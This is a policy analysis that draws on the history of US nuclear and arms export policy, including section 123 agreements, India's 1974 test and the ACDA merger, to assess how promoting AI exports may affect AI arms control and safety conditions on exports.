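After the Second World War the US government kept nuclear technology to itself. A 1946 law allowed no private commercial use and created what *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-62*, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) history, calls "a virtual government monopoly". In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful uses such as electricity and medicine. His policy, Atoms for Peace, combined promotion with restraint, because countries that accepted the technology promised to use it only for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, began work in 1957.

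India was an early customer. Canada agreed in 1955 to provide a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States agreed to supply the heavy water it needed to run, according to the Nuclear Museum. India promised to use the heavy water for research and other peaceful purposes. Neither supplier insisted on strong safeguards, meaning the inspections and record-keeping that show whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons.

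India took plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel and, on 18 May 1974, exploded a nuclear device. It called this a "peaceful nuclear explosion", a term that was more plausible then than now because American and Soviet engineers had also studied using nuclear explosions to dig canals and mines. The State Department had warned India in 1970 that it would not accept such an explosion as peaceful. Schneider (1974), in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a cable from the US embassy in New Delhi on the day of the test, reported that India read the agreement differently and found no deceit in Indian officials' earlier statements. The two governments had signed a promise without agreeing on what "peaceful" meant, and the Pax Silica declaration repeats this mistake with the word "trustworthy".

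The documents in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) suggest that US neglect, more than salesmanship, was to blame for India's test. In February 1972, the State Department's intelligence bureau predicted that India would probably describe a nuclear explosion as consistent with its agreements. That September, officials from several agencies recommended ways to discourage a test, but Henry Kissinger did not act on their study. Nixon and Kissinger were busy with Vietnam, China and the Soviet Union, and had little interest in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which India had refused to sign.

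Refusing to help India might not have prevented a bomb. Sarkar shows in *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion* that India had negotiated a reactor agreement with France in 1951, two years before Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech. When Canada stopped supplying fuel and equipment after India's 1974 test, the Soviet Union took its place. Still, most of the plutonium for the device came from a reactor that Canada and the United States had helped India run, and they had asked for very little in return.

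### How a section 123 agreement turns a sale into a commitment

Since 1954, section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act has required an agreement between governments before American companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel. After India's nuclear test, Congress made the terms much stricter in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. A country without nuclear weapons now has to accept comprehensive safeguards (Kerr and Nikitin, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, 2026). These safeguards let the IAEA inspect all the nuclear material in the country's peaceful programme, including material from other suppliers.

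Suppose a power company in the Philippines wants an American reactor. The Philippine agreement took effect in July 2024, so the first three of these steps are already complete:

1. The two governments negotiate. The Secretary of State leads for the United States and needs the Secretary of Energy's consent. The Philippines has to accept nine conditions, including promises not to use American material in "any nuclear explosive device", not to pass it on without American consent, and not to enrich or reprocess it without American approval.
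2. State assesses the risk. It writes a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement on whether the safeguards are good enough, with a classified annex prepared with the director of national intelligence.
3. The president declares in writing that the agreement will promote American security without unreasonable risk. Congress then has 90 days in session to review it, and it takes effect unless Congress passes a law against it. If the president has waived any of the nine conditions, Congress must pass a law in favour.
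4. The American company applies for an export licence. The agreement permits sales but doesn't guarantee any, and the NRC checks each export against a similar list of conditions.
5. The obligations continue after delivery. Safeguards apply to the reactor, and to any plutonium it produces, for as long as the Philippines has them, even if the agreement ends. If the Philippines tested a nuclear weapon, the United States would have to stop exports unless the president waived the rule, and could demand its equipment back.

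To get a reactor for its power company, the government has accepted inspections of the country's whole civil nuclear programme. It has also agreed not to use the exports for any nuclear explosion, even one it calls peaceful, which closes the loophole India used. The buyer can't have the reactor without these safeguards, so an American ambassador who promotes the reactor is also promoting the safeguards. This is the best precedent for the view that export promotion can support restraint. DiNanno's arms-control staff still negotiate the agreements.

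The last step would be hard to carry out because nobody could easily ship a used, radioactive reactor back across the Pacific. The threat to stop supplying fuel and parts probably matters more, and it works best when the buyer has no other supplier. The 1978 law also required the president to "vigorously seek" the new conditions for material already sold under older agreements, according to the U.S. Code, but a country that already had its reactor had less reason to accept them.

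Congress has sometimes kept the conditions even when American companies lost sales. It approved a nuclear cooperation agreement with China in 1985 but barred export licences until the president certified that China would use the items only for peaceful purposes and reported on China's non-proliferation policies. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown, Congress also suspended cooperation under the agreement. President Bill Clinton made the required certification in January 1998, and cooperation could begin that March. American reactor companies had waited more than 12 years to enter the Chinese market, and Nvidia seems unlikely to wait that long today.

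In 2006, by contrast, Congress exempted India from some of the requirements, although India had nuclear weapons and remained outside the NPT. According to Holum's *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again*, State's own non-proliferation experts objected that Washington would seem to use the treaty against adversaries while excusing its friends. They lost the argument inside the department, which wanted closer relations with India. Holum thinks the nuclear deal would have gone through anyway, but that stronger advocates might have got India to promise to give up its weapons eventually.

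The law leaves other important terms to negotiation. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, the two processes that can produce material for a bomb. A State Department spokesman called the agreement "the gold standard". Congress has never required every buyer to make that promise, so American negotiators have to persuade each one separately, and a buyer can reply that its neighbour got better terms.

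### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

The United States also had to decide whether one agency should both promote and regulate nuclear power at home. The 1954 law gave both jobs to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History* describes the AEC's goal as protecting the public "without imposing excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry". By the 1960s, a growing number of critics said the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too lax.

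The AEC's priorities gave them reason to worry. According to an NRC history, the agency devoted most of its attention and resources to nuclear weapons and to promoting commercial power, which left regulation as the smallest of its three main jobs. This resembles promotion crowding out regulation by taking staff and money, although weapons work took them too.

By 1974, supporters of nuclear power wanted to separate the AEC's two jobs as much as its critics did, perhaps because a regulator the public distrusted was bad for the industry. President Gerald Ford signed the law breaking up the agency on 11 October, five months after India's test. The NRC took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and development. Both opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). Besides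 ending the conflict of interest, the Senate Committee on Government Operations wanted to bring scattered energy research under one agency.

In AI, the Commerce Department resembles the Atomic Energy Commission more closely than the State Department does. Its offices for promoting AI packages and licensing chips are separate, but both answer to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Nuclear exports need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent body that doesn't promote exports, although the president can overrule it unless Congress objects. Moving AI licences to a similar body would protect reviewers from commercial pressure, but it wouldn't produce arms-control talks, which the NRC doesn't conduct either.

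### Carter's restraint and Reagan's reversal

Arms sales are a more direct test of what happens when a president tells embassies to stop selling. During the 1976 campaign, Carter said that the United States couldn't be both the leading champion of peace and the leading supplier of weapons. According to his *Remarks on U.S. Arms Sales Policy* (1977), world arms sales exceeded $20 billion, and the United States accounted for more than half of them.

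President Carter signed *Presidential Directive/NSC–13* on 13 May 1977, making arms sales an "exceptional" tool of foreign policy. It ordered a cut in the dollar volume of new sales for the following year. It also barred the United States from being the first to introduce a more powerful type of weapon into a region, and from selling a new weapon before its own forces had it. NATO members, Japan, Australia and New Zealand were largely exempt, and Carter promised to honour American commitments to Israel.

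The directive also told embassies not to promote arms sales "without specific authorization". Companies needed State's approval before the government would license them to promote sales. On 31 August, State sent embassies detailed instructions that became known as the "leprosy letter", presumably because arms salesmen felt diplomats were treating them like lepers. An air attaché who would once have introduced an American manufacturer to the local defence ministry now had to ask Washington first.

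*Arms Transfers and Trade*, an encyclopedia article from American Foreign Relations, reports that American arms sales outside NATO fell from $9.3 billion in the 1977 fiscal year to $8.4 billion in 1979, or about 10 per cent before adjusting for inflation. But in February 1978 Carter approved the sale of 200 combat aircraft to Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Israel, and six months later he gave preliminary approval to another $12 billion in weapons for Iran. He gave up the ceiling in 1979.

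GAO's *U.S. Conventional Arms Transfer Policy* (1979) found that officials kept no systematic record of the sales they had refused and that diplomats and military officers abroad were unsure of their roles. After examining 50 requests, GAO also found that approval tended to become more likely as a request moved through review. No other supplier would join the effort to restrain sales, so a refused customer could often buy elsewhere.

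Carter tried to solve that last problem by negotiating with the largest competitor. American and Soviet delegations held four rounds of talks on limiting arms sales, starting in December 1977. Carter wanted his delegation to use the May 1978 round in Helsinki to find out whether the Soviets were serious, according to the State Department's *Presidential Directive/NSC–36*. The two sides agreed on some principles and terms but never on a specific limit. State had predicted "concrete results" from the fourth round, in Mexico City. NZPA's *Arms-limit talks sag* reported that it ended on 15 December 1978 with only an agreement to meet again, with no date set, and the two sides never did.

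The Soviet government complained that the Americans had sharply changed course during the last round of talks and then declined to hold a meeting they had agreed to (State Department's *Paper Prepared by the Soviet Government*). In a later conversation, Carter told Soviet officials that the talks should have begun with regions where neither country had long-standing commitments, which would have excluded American clients such as South Korea and Soviet ones such as Vietnam. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, offered to resume the talks, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

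Reagan replaced Carter's directive on 8 July 1981. Under the new policy, American officials abroad would give licensed arms companies "the same courtesies and assistance" as other American exporters (Reagan Library, 1981). The policy described arms sales as an essential part of American defence and called for each request to be judged on its merits. Reagan also professed a "genuine interest" in restraint, but said the United States would not hold back alone because the Soviet Union and most other suppliers had shown little or no interest in it.

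Sales through the Pentagon's main programme rose from $8.2 billion in the 1981 fiscal year to $20.9 billion in 1982. The embassies' new instructions probably explain only a small part of the increase. Reagan had also dropped the ceiling and eased repayment terms for poorer countries. One package for Saudi Arabia, including five radar aircraft, was worth $8.5 billion, about two-thirds of the increase if all of it counted towards 1982. That deal survived a Senate vote by 52 to 48 after Reagan lobbied hard for it.

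The sequence of events counts against the claim that promotion crowds out restraint. The talks with Moscow failed while embassies were under orders not to promote arms sales, and Reagan lifted those orders two and a half years after the talks ended. Security commitments and the rivalry with the Soviet Union damaged the talks more than arms promotion did. Carter's experience also suggests that telling diplomats to stop promoting AI exports would not by itself produce an agreement on AI.

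A president's instructions may matter less than they seem to. In the doctoral thesis *The Conventional Arms Transfer Policies and Practices*, Spear asks why Carter and Reagan declared such different policies but acted so similarly. Much of the answer is that Carter's own appointees and career officials opposed restraint and gradually weakened it. An order to promote AI exports could meet similar resistance from officials who prefer arms control, although well-financed companies are pushing for exports and Carter's policy had no such support.

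Later presidents also sought both to promote arms sales and to restrain them. President Bill Clinton's policy included helping American arms companies win foreign contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Conventional Arms Transfers*. A 2014 policy under President Barack Obama supported sales to allies while promoting restraint by all suppliers. The Stimson Center's *United States Releases New Arms Transfer Policy* called this "somewhat paradoxical".

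### An arms-control agency outside State

In his *Letter to the President of the Senate* (1961), President John F. Kennedy asked Congress for a separate arms control agency whose director would have direct access to the president and attend National Security Council meetings on disarmament. Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) that September but limited its independence. *Public Law 87-297* (1961) made the director the main adviser to both the president and the secretary of state, and put most of the director's work under the secretary's direction.

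The case for a separate agency was that State tries to keep good relations with other countries, while arms control often means annoying them. For example, Graham (2008), in *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process*, says that the bureau responsible for relations with Pakistan would often oppose pressing the country about its nuclear programme. Graham, who had been ACDA's general counsel and acting director, told senators that State usually put good relations first in such disputes.

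The NPT is the best evidence for this view. In the 1960s State resisted the treaty because it wanted a shared nuclear force with its NATO allies. ACDA, by Graham's account, argued for the treaty almost alone within the government. It then led the American side in the negotiations. State was protecting an alliance project rather than exports, but the same reasoning applies to an ambassador who needs a government's goodwill for a data-centre contract and would rather not bring up the subject of its drones.

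Opponents said the agency had outlived its purpose. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, regarded it as a superfluous "Cold War" body, according to *ACDA USIA Merger into State* (2016) by ADST, an oral-history group for diplomats. The Heritage Foundation's *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* argued that too little remained to negotiate to justify an annual budget of $61.2 million. The Stimson Center, which wanted to restructure the agency, made the more damaging point in *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that other parts of the government now had much of the same expertise. It added that the most influential arms-control advisers under Reagan and the first President Bush, who concluded several major treaties, had worked at State.

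Helms secured the merger by bargaining with the Clinton administration, which needed a Senate vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention that he could delay. The Arms Control Association's *Not with a bang but a whimper* notes that Clinton's secretaries of state had also wanted to absorb the agency. Its 250 employees joined State on 1 April 1999, according to Government Executive's *Federal agency disappears into the night* (1999), although some later accounts put the merger at the end of that year.

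John Holum, ACDA's last director, negotiated protections for the agency's independent advice. The new under secretary, whose post DiNanno now holds, could attend National Security Council meetings on arms control and send the president a dissenting memo. The memo had to go through the Secretary of State, who could comment on it but not block it.

The protections didn't last. Holum became the first under secretary, but his successor, John Bolton, disliked formal arms control. In 2005 State merged the arms-control and non-proliferation bureaus, and by 2013 Holum had concluded that the merger had failed. *Organizing for Arms Control*, a Harvard paper by Ratz, found that it had weakened the government's analysis and decisions, and that the top arms-control official could hardly ever go to the president over a disagreement with the secretary of state. Ratz uses the phrase "crowding out" to describe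 career diplomats taking senior posts from technical experts.

Holum and Graham were defending their own agency, and the record since 1999 is mixed. State negotiated New START in 2010 without a separate ACDA, under a president who wanted the treaty. ACDA achieved much less when the White House was hostile, and in 1973 Nixon cut its budget by 30 per cent. A separate agency can keep experts together and make sure the president hears their case, but the president can still reject it.

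The merger also changed the section 123 process. The 1998 law that abolished ACDA moved responsibility for writing each nuclear agreement's proliferation assessment from the agency's director to the Secretary of State, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*. The department that negotiates a nuclear deal, and may want it for diplomatic reasons, now also judges its proliferation risk. An AI agreement modeled on this process would have the same weakness unless someone outside State wrote the assessment. An opinion article in The Hill urged President Biden to restore an independent agency, partly to prepare for an arms race in AI.

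### Where AI differs

Section 123 depends on inspectors being able to keep track of nuclear material. They can weigh uranium, seal a container of spent fuel and notice when some is missing. AI chips can be tracked this way to some extent, but asking a buyer to return a trained model would achieve nothing because the buyer could keep a copy. A company that runs its model on its own servers can still cut a customer off, as Anthropic did in June, which is closer to withholding reactor fuel than to demanding its return.

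Private companies also developed AI and were selling it worldwide before any government set conditions. In 1954 the US government controlled the nuclear technology that other countries wanted, and no commercial industry existed to object to its terms. A rule requiring foreign hospitals to accept inspections before using an American model would take away the inspection-free access many already have. They could switch to a Chinese open-weight model, much as India turned to Soviet supplies, but much faster.

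The 1978 law relied on an inspection agency that was already 21 years old. No equivalent agency exists for AI, and governments have not agreed on what its inspectors would look for. A nuclear inspector mainly needs to know whether material has gone missing, while an AI inspector would have to test whether a model can help build a biological weapon, and the result could change when a user discovered a new jailbreak. Officials can check the current security conditions on American AI packages on paper before a sale, but checking the safety conditions some advocates propose would require continuing access to the model and probably to its developer.

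Even a well-designed AI version of section 123 would restrain only the buyer. The United States kept building nuclear weapons while requiring its customers not to, and the limits on its own arsenal came from separate talks with Moscow.

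## Arguments over whether promotion and restraint conflict

Past nuclear and arms sales leave open how promoting AI exports will affect arms control. Promotion may displace diplomacy on restraint, or the president's preferences may determine both. Exports may help restraint by giving Washington something to bargain with. Promotion and restraint may also hardly affect each other, because different people work on them. Several of these could be true at once. For example, an export drive could weaken talks on military AI and still lead more countries to guard their chips.

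### Crowding out

The argument has three premises, and any one of them would be enough to reduce restraint diplomacy to some extent:

1. Senior officials have limited time, and export work takes some that would have gone to arms control.
2. Officials who promote exports get credit for removing constraints on American products.
3. Other governments distrust limits when the country proposing them also sells the technology.

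Nobody seems to have published the whole argument about AI, but several people have made parts of it. Graham told senators that the State Department puts good relations ahead of arms control, and Klare links the American votes at the UN to technology executives' complaints.

It is plausible that promoting exports takes time officials could spend on arms control. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that the government spent a year on intensive high-level talks with the UAE before the AI agreements of May 2025, and doubts that it could do the same in dozens of countries. Officials warned in July 2026 that both State and Commerce were short of staff for commercial diplomacy, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*. But the committee on export financing that Rubio chairs first met almost a year after the order, so his formal export duties can't have taken much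 of his time. It's also unclear whether he would have spent that time on arms control or on other work, such as tariffs.

The evidence about incentives is better. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, which supports the programme, says diplomatic help may include "dissuading burdensome foreign regulation". An economic officer can cite a withdrawn data law in a performance review, but has nothing to report after leaving a sensible safety law alone. This would explain Rubio's cables on data laws quite well, but not why State stopped working on the Political Declaration, which placed almost no burden on American sellers.

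Vivek Chilukuri, in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), saw a tension between calling for American "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology. He thought foreign governments worried that Washington would use their dependence against them, as it had in trade. Chinese scholars are suspicious for a different reason. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes the United States as exporting its security standards along with its technology, and calls the result "rule reshaping".

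American companies were already selling AI around the world in 2023 and 2024, when dozens of states endorsed the Political Declaration, so the sales evidently didn't ruin Washington's credibility at the time. Tariffs, threats against allies and the sudden loss of Anthropic's models have probably done more damage since. Distrust could still grow if the diplomats who propose limits on AI have recently tried to sell it.

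### Common cause

On this view, the export order didn't cause the retreat from military AI norms. Trump wants American companies to dominate AI and doesn't want other governments to limit American power, so he would have chosen both policies anyway. Just Security's article on the A Coruña summit comes close to this view, treating the retreat as part of a larger change. It cites a National Defense Strategy that calls the "rules-based international order" a "cloud-castle" abstraction, and Trump's remark that he doesn't "need international law".

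Work on the Political Declaration stopped when the administration changed in 2025. Trump signed the export order on 23 July that year, so if the work had already stopped by then, the order can't have caused it to stop.

But the commercial goal is older than Executive Order 14320. On 23 January 2025, three days after taking office, Trump signed another order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as quoted in GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion*. The Gulf agreements followed in May. The timing therefore rules out Executive Order 14320 as the reason the process stopped, but the wish to sell AI could still have played a part.

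Trump's officials seem to mind limits much less when they write the limits themselves. A government that cared only about sales would have had no reason to abandon the Political Declaration or oppose the UN's scientific panel, as this administration did. The administration has also imposed its own limits that reduce sales. The November licence requirements for five countries, for example, gave companies with pending sales 90 days to obtain licences, as Johnson reported.

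Sales to China don't fit this pattern. The Commerce Department approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals spanned six months. The United States could have refused all of these licences without consulting another government, so dislike of global governance can't explain why it approved them. Commercial interests must have some influence of their own, perhaps along with Trump's wish for better relations with Xi.

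### Whether the order could prevent a revival

Even if the order didn't stop the Political Declaration process, it might make the process harder to restart. Suppose a software error causes a drone swarm to kill civilians in 2027, and State's arms-control staff propose reconvening the working groups. The order doesn't forbid this, but officials in the economic bureaus could object that stricter testing would delay the military software in some export packages. They could cite a presidential order, while the arms-control staff could cite only a promise in a non-binding declaration.

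The loss of the officials who ran the working groups is a bigger obstacle to reviving the process than the order is. A president who wanted the process back could revoke the order in a day, but replacing those officials might take years. If middle powers carried on without Washington, as Horowitz and Kahn advise, the United States would at least have a forum to rejoin.

### Mutual support

Foreign governments want American chips and computing, and the US government can withhold both until a buyer accepts its terms. If those terms include security, testing and monitoring, every sale commits the buyer to some restraint, as reactor sales do under section 123 agreements. Of the four positions, this one has the most supporters among Washington think tanks, although most of those supporters are more interested in security than in AI safety.

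GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, argued in early 2025 for financing foreign data centres and training foreign users while "enforcing strong security standards". That May, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) discussed using chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states", countries that have ties to both Washington and Beijing. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes that the government say in advance how export rules will vary with a chip's features, which would give manufacturers a reason to build in safety and security.

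In December 2025, Commerce received two proposals for its own programme. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) would require American participants to follow national security safeguards that depend on their place in the stack, so a chip maker would presumably have different duties from an app developer. IFP's proposal is more detailed and is the closest to a draft contract. It would apply to packages that give a foreign country direct access to large amounts of advanced computing, and would mostly exempt small sales.

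### The terms a contract would need

IFP's terms are mainly about keeping chips away from adversaries. A contract meant to reduce the danger from AI models themselves would need more:

| Subject | IFP's security terms | What a safety contract would add |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Companies certify that the exports will serve approved commercial purposes | A list of uses that require testing first, such as controlling a power grid |
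| Location | Hardware stays at the approved site | Nothing further |
| Records | What each site received, when, and where it is now | Logs of very large training runs |
| Inspection | BIS may visit and see the records | Testers may examine the model, and again after each major update |
| Reporting | Companies report breaches, changes of ownership and risks of diversion | They also report dangerous behaviour by the model |
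| Breach | No penalty listed | Who may suspend the service, on what evidence, and how the buyer can appeal |

Suppose a company in São Paulo rents 20,000 American chips and uses them to train a model for biology research. Under IFP's terms, BIS could confirm that the chips were still in São Paulo and that no Chinese company had bought them, but it might never learn that the model could help someone design a pathogen. Under the fuller contract, the data centre would log the training run and testers would examine the finished model. If the model failed, an official named in the contract could suspend the service until the company fixed the problem.

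IFP also suggests supplying buyers with a "Sovereign Evaluations Toolkit", software and hardware for testing American models, which would do more for AI safety than IFP's contract terms. A health ministry could check whether a model helps with biological weapons, how easily users can jailbreak it, and whether it complies with local law. Confidential computing, which protects data and software inside the chip while it runs, could let the ministry test closed models without being able to copy their weights.

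IFP presents the toolkit as a way to win buyers' trust and wants the government to favour packages that include it, which makes the toolkit easier for an export official to accept than an inspection. The toolkit also gives the buyer more control, whereas most of the other terms give Washington more. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) points out that partners may set the rules for using an AI system while the underlying chips, models and cloud services remain American or American-controlled. A buyer with its own tests would still depend on the supplier but would have better grounds for refusing a bad model.

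A weakness of the toolkit as a safety measure is that a ministry might find a serious danger and use the model anyway. The contract would have to specify which results prevent deployment and require the buyer to share them with the developer.

Commerce's call for proposals required neither testing nor inspections, but Qatar's agreement with the United States shows that a buyer will accept some monitoring. Under the November 2026 agreement, the Commerce Department will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with up to 100,000 for Qatar's national AI company and up to 200,000 for data centres that American companies run there. Qatar accepted rules on physical access, remote access and customer identity checks, and BIS will monitor compliance. The announcement doesn't mention testing models or limiting what anyone may train.

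### Whether a seller in a race will waive its conditions

One objection is that the United States wants AI exports too much to insist on conditions. If Washington believes that China will supply any buyer it turns away, it will drop any condition a buyer dislikes.

Recent events give the objection some support. In July 2026 the United States made it easier to export AI chips, military equipment and satellites to the UAE (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found it unclear what Washington got in return. The licences for sales to China are more troubling, because some went to companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, although Inquisitr notes that the Pentagon listed some of the buyers only after Commerce had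 approved their licences. Still, Commerce allowed only about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to send.

For advanced chips, though, competition from China gives Washington little reason to waive export conditions. IFP estimates that American vendors produced around 11 million AI data-centre chips in 2025, while estimates for Chinese production range from 200,000 to 805,000, far below what China itself needs. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited IFP's estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026. IFP wants conditions on exports, but the gap is so large that even a big error in its figures wouldn't change the conclusion. A country that wants 100,000 advanced chips next year can't get them from China. The UAE's easier terms may have had more to do with what else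 it could offer, including help with American strategy towards Iran, than with any fear of Huawei.

Models are different because a customer that dislikes the conditions can switch to a Chinese open-weight model. GPPi says several of these now compete near the technological frontier. It therefore makes sense to attach conditions to large amounts of computing power and leave ordinary applications alone, as IFP proposes.

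Washington's leverage also depends on having something to withhold. IAPS notes that the Gulf states had to negotiate in 2025 because the United States required licences for the chips they wanted. Where companies can export freely, they can ignore the programme and its conditions. Winter-Levy and Tawil warned in Just Security that the programme may mostly support sales that would happen anyway. If so, a company loses little by refusing a condition it dislikes. GPPi adds that the 78 applications, which officials presented as a success, were far fewer than former Commerce officials had expected. Burdensome terms might have reduced the number further.

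A company that does need the programme has more reason to accept conditions. Besides faster export reviews, approved consortia get priority in talks with foreign governments and in referrals for federal financing, according to Stan. Faster reviews are worth more in countries where exporters need a licence. Since November, these have included Brazil and Indonesia, two of the markets IFP most wanted the programme to target. Commerce could offer quicker approval there in return for testing.

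The State Department might prefer to ask chip buyers for something other than safety terms. GPPi worries that Washington could give buyers access to restricted chips only if they also buy American technology across the rest of the stack. If an official has already used a buyer's need for chips to sell it American cloud services and models, the official will find it harder to demand inspections too. Putting the safety terms in law would help, because the official couldn't trade them away and the buyer would know it.

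### Separate offices under one Secretary

The fourth position is that State can promote exports without harming arms control because different people do the two jobs. On this view, arms control advocates should worry about the size of DiNanno's staff, not Helberg's. Few people seem to defend this position explicitly, but State's organisation chart suggests it. GPPi also finds that views on AI differ within and among State, Commerce and the White House science office, so offices under the same president don't necessarily act together.

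The argument that promotion and restraint don't conflict because separate offices handle them is mostly right about routine work. State could double the number of officers promoting AI exports and still send the same experts to a disarmament meeting. But the offices no longer work independently when both need the Secretary's approval for the same country.

Suppose DiNanno's arms-control staff want the UAE to adopt testing standards for military AI, while Helberg's economic staff are trying to close a sale there that includes military software. DiNanno's staff draft an instruction to the embassy. Helberg's staff object that the request would delay the contract, and the disagreement goes to Rubio in a memo with both recommendations. The sale has a dollar figure and a signing date, so Rubio would give up a visible success if he put the testing standards first.

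If DiNanno lost, he could normally hope that the National Security Council staff would raise the matter with the president. But as of July, Rubio was also acting national security adviser, so an appeal to the White House might lead back to Rubio. He also chairs the committee on export financing. Because Rubio makes so many of the final decisions, having separate staffs doesn't provide much protection.

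Having one person in charge of both promotion and restraint can sometimes help restraint. IFP wants State, as the committee's chair, to guide the balance between commercial value and security. A secretary who cared about testing could tell both under secretaries to put it in the same contract. Complete separation would make it harder to use exports as leverage, because the economic officials can offer the chips a buyer wants, and the arms-control officials know what to ask for in return.

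### What safety advocates could do

Working with arms-control officials is the cheapest option. Advocates could give them a draft definition of a dangerous training run, a method for checking a data centre's records, or a plan for talks that State could use after an accident. An outside group can spend six months on a question that a government expert has to answer in an afternoon, but it would need to hire people who understand both inspections and AI, who are scarce. The main risk is that the work has no effect. DiNanno's staff can't open negotiations without support from their superiors, and they may take up only the ideas that restrict China.

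Seeking conditions on exports could produce results sooner, since Commerce is already approving packages. Advocates would need lawyers and engineers who could write terms companies will accept. They would also have to help improve a programme whose purpose is to spread AI quickly, which some would find hard to justify. A weak condition could make things worse if it gave a dangerous product official approval.

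Another risk is that safety becomes a selling point against China. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location verification for advanced chips, shows how this can happen. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, endorsed it because an estimated 140,000 chips reached China illicitly in 2024. The group's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* cites Chinese missiles and human rights abuses, and compares selling chips to China with selling it F-35 fighters. These concerns are serious, and they probably persuade more members of Congress than a warning about AI escaping human control would. But the argument doesn't depend on AI models themselves being dangerous.

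Location verification could still be useful for safety. Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* notes that traditional inspections have covered less than 1 per cent of goods, and an automatic system could cover far more. Like the cargo platform in Panama, it might help inspectors count chips, but the Atlantic Council acknowledges that a chip's location doesn't reveal its use. If American officials come to equate "safe" with "not Chinese", they will have no reason to look further when an American model turns out to be dangerous. Chinese officials may refuse a verification system that its supporters promoted as a weapon against them. Advocates could reduce both risks by backing only tests that American models must also pass.

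Advocates of AI arms control could work through middle powers instead of the US government. They could pay for technical experts to work in small defence ministries, or help the hosts of the next summit on military AI draft a text. This work is slow and needs several years of funding. The resulting rules might bind only countries that build little advanced AI, and American embassies might treat them as trade barriers.

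But middle powers are also customers, and they can set conditions without asking the State Department. If Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia all required the same safety tests in their public tenders, American companies would have a commercial reason to pass them. American diplomats would find it awkward to object to tests that the United States had supplied in an evaluation toolkit. This would work only if the buyers agreed on the tests and kept requiring them even when a supplier offered one country a discount.

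Congress could do the most, because it can create duties that the next Secretary of State can't drop by changing a memo. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bipartisan bill that would give Congress oversight of advanced chip exports. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would have required the Secretary of Commerce to assess, in consultation with the public, whether security mechanisms on chips could better detect diversion. The document in which a Senate committee asks State for a strategy on Pax Silica also covers foreign AI technologies and supply chains, according to Bureaucracy Times.

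None of these concerns arms control for AI. A law that did could require three things of State:

- an annual count of the staff who work on military AI and on AI exports, so that Congress could see whether one was growing at the other's expense
- a risk assessment for the largest export packages, written by someone outside the offices that promote them
- a report on whether the United States is keeping its promises under the Political Declaration, and if not, why not

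Reporting requirements are easier to pass than mandates, and they can reveal a lot. The public knows about the 879,868 chips because the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records in November. But a department can submit reports late, classify the interesting parts or fill them with generalities. Advocates would need allies on the committees who read the reports and ask questions.

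A mandate to negotiate would be stronger in theory, but Congress can't make a president bargain seriously. Trump could send a junior delegation to one meeting with China and report that he had complied. Congress has more control over exports because it can forbid a sale until the buyer accepts certain terms. Passing such a law could take years of lobbying against well-financed companies, and sponsors may add provisions against China to win votes. Advocates would then have to decide whether they could accept a law that required safety tests abroad but not in the United States.
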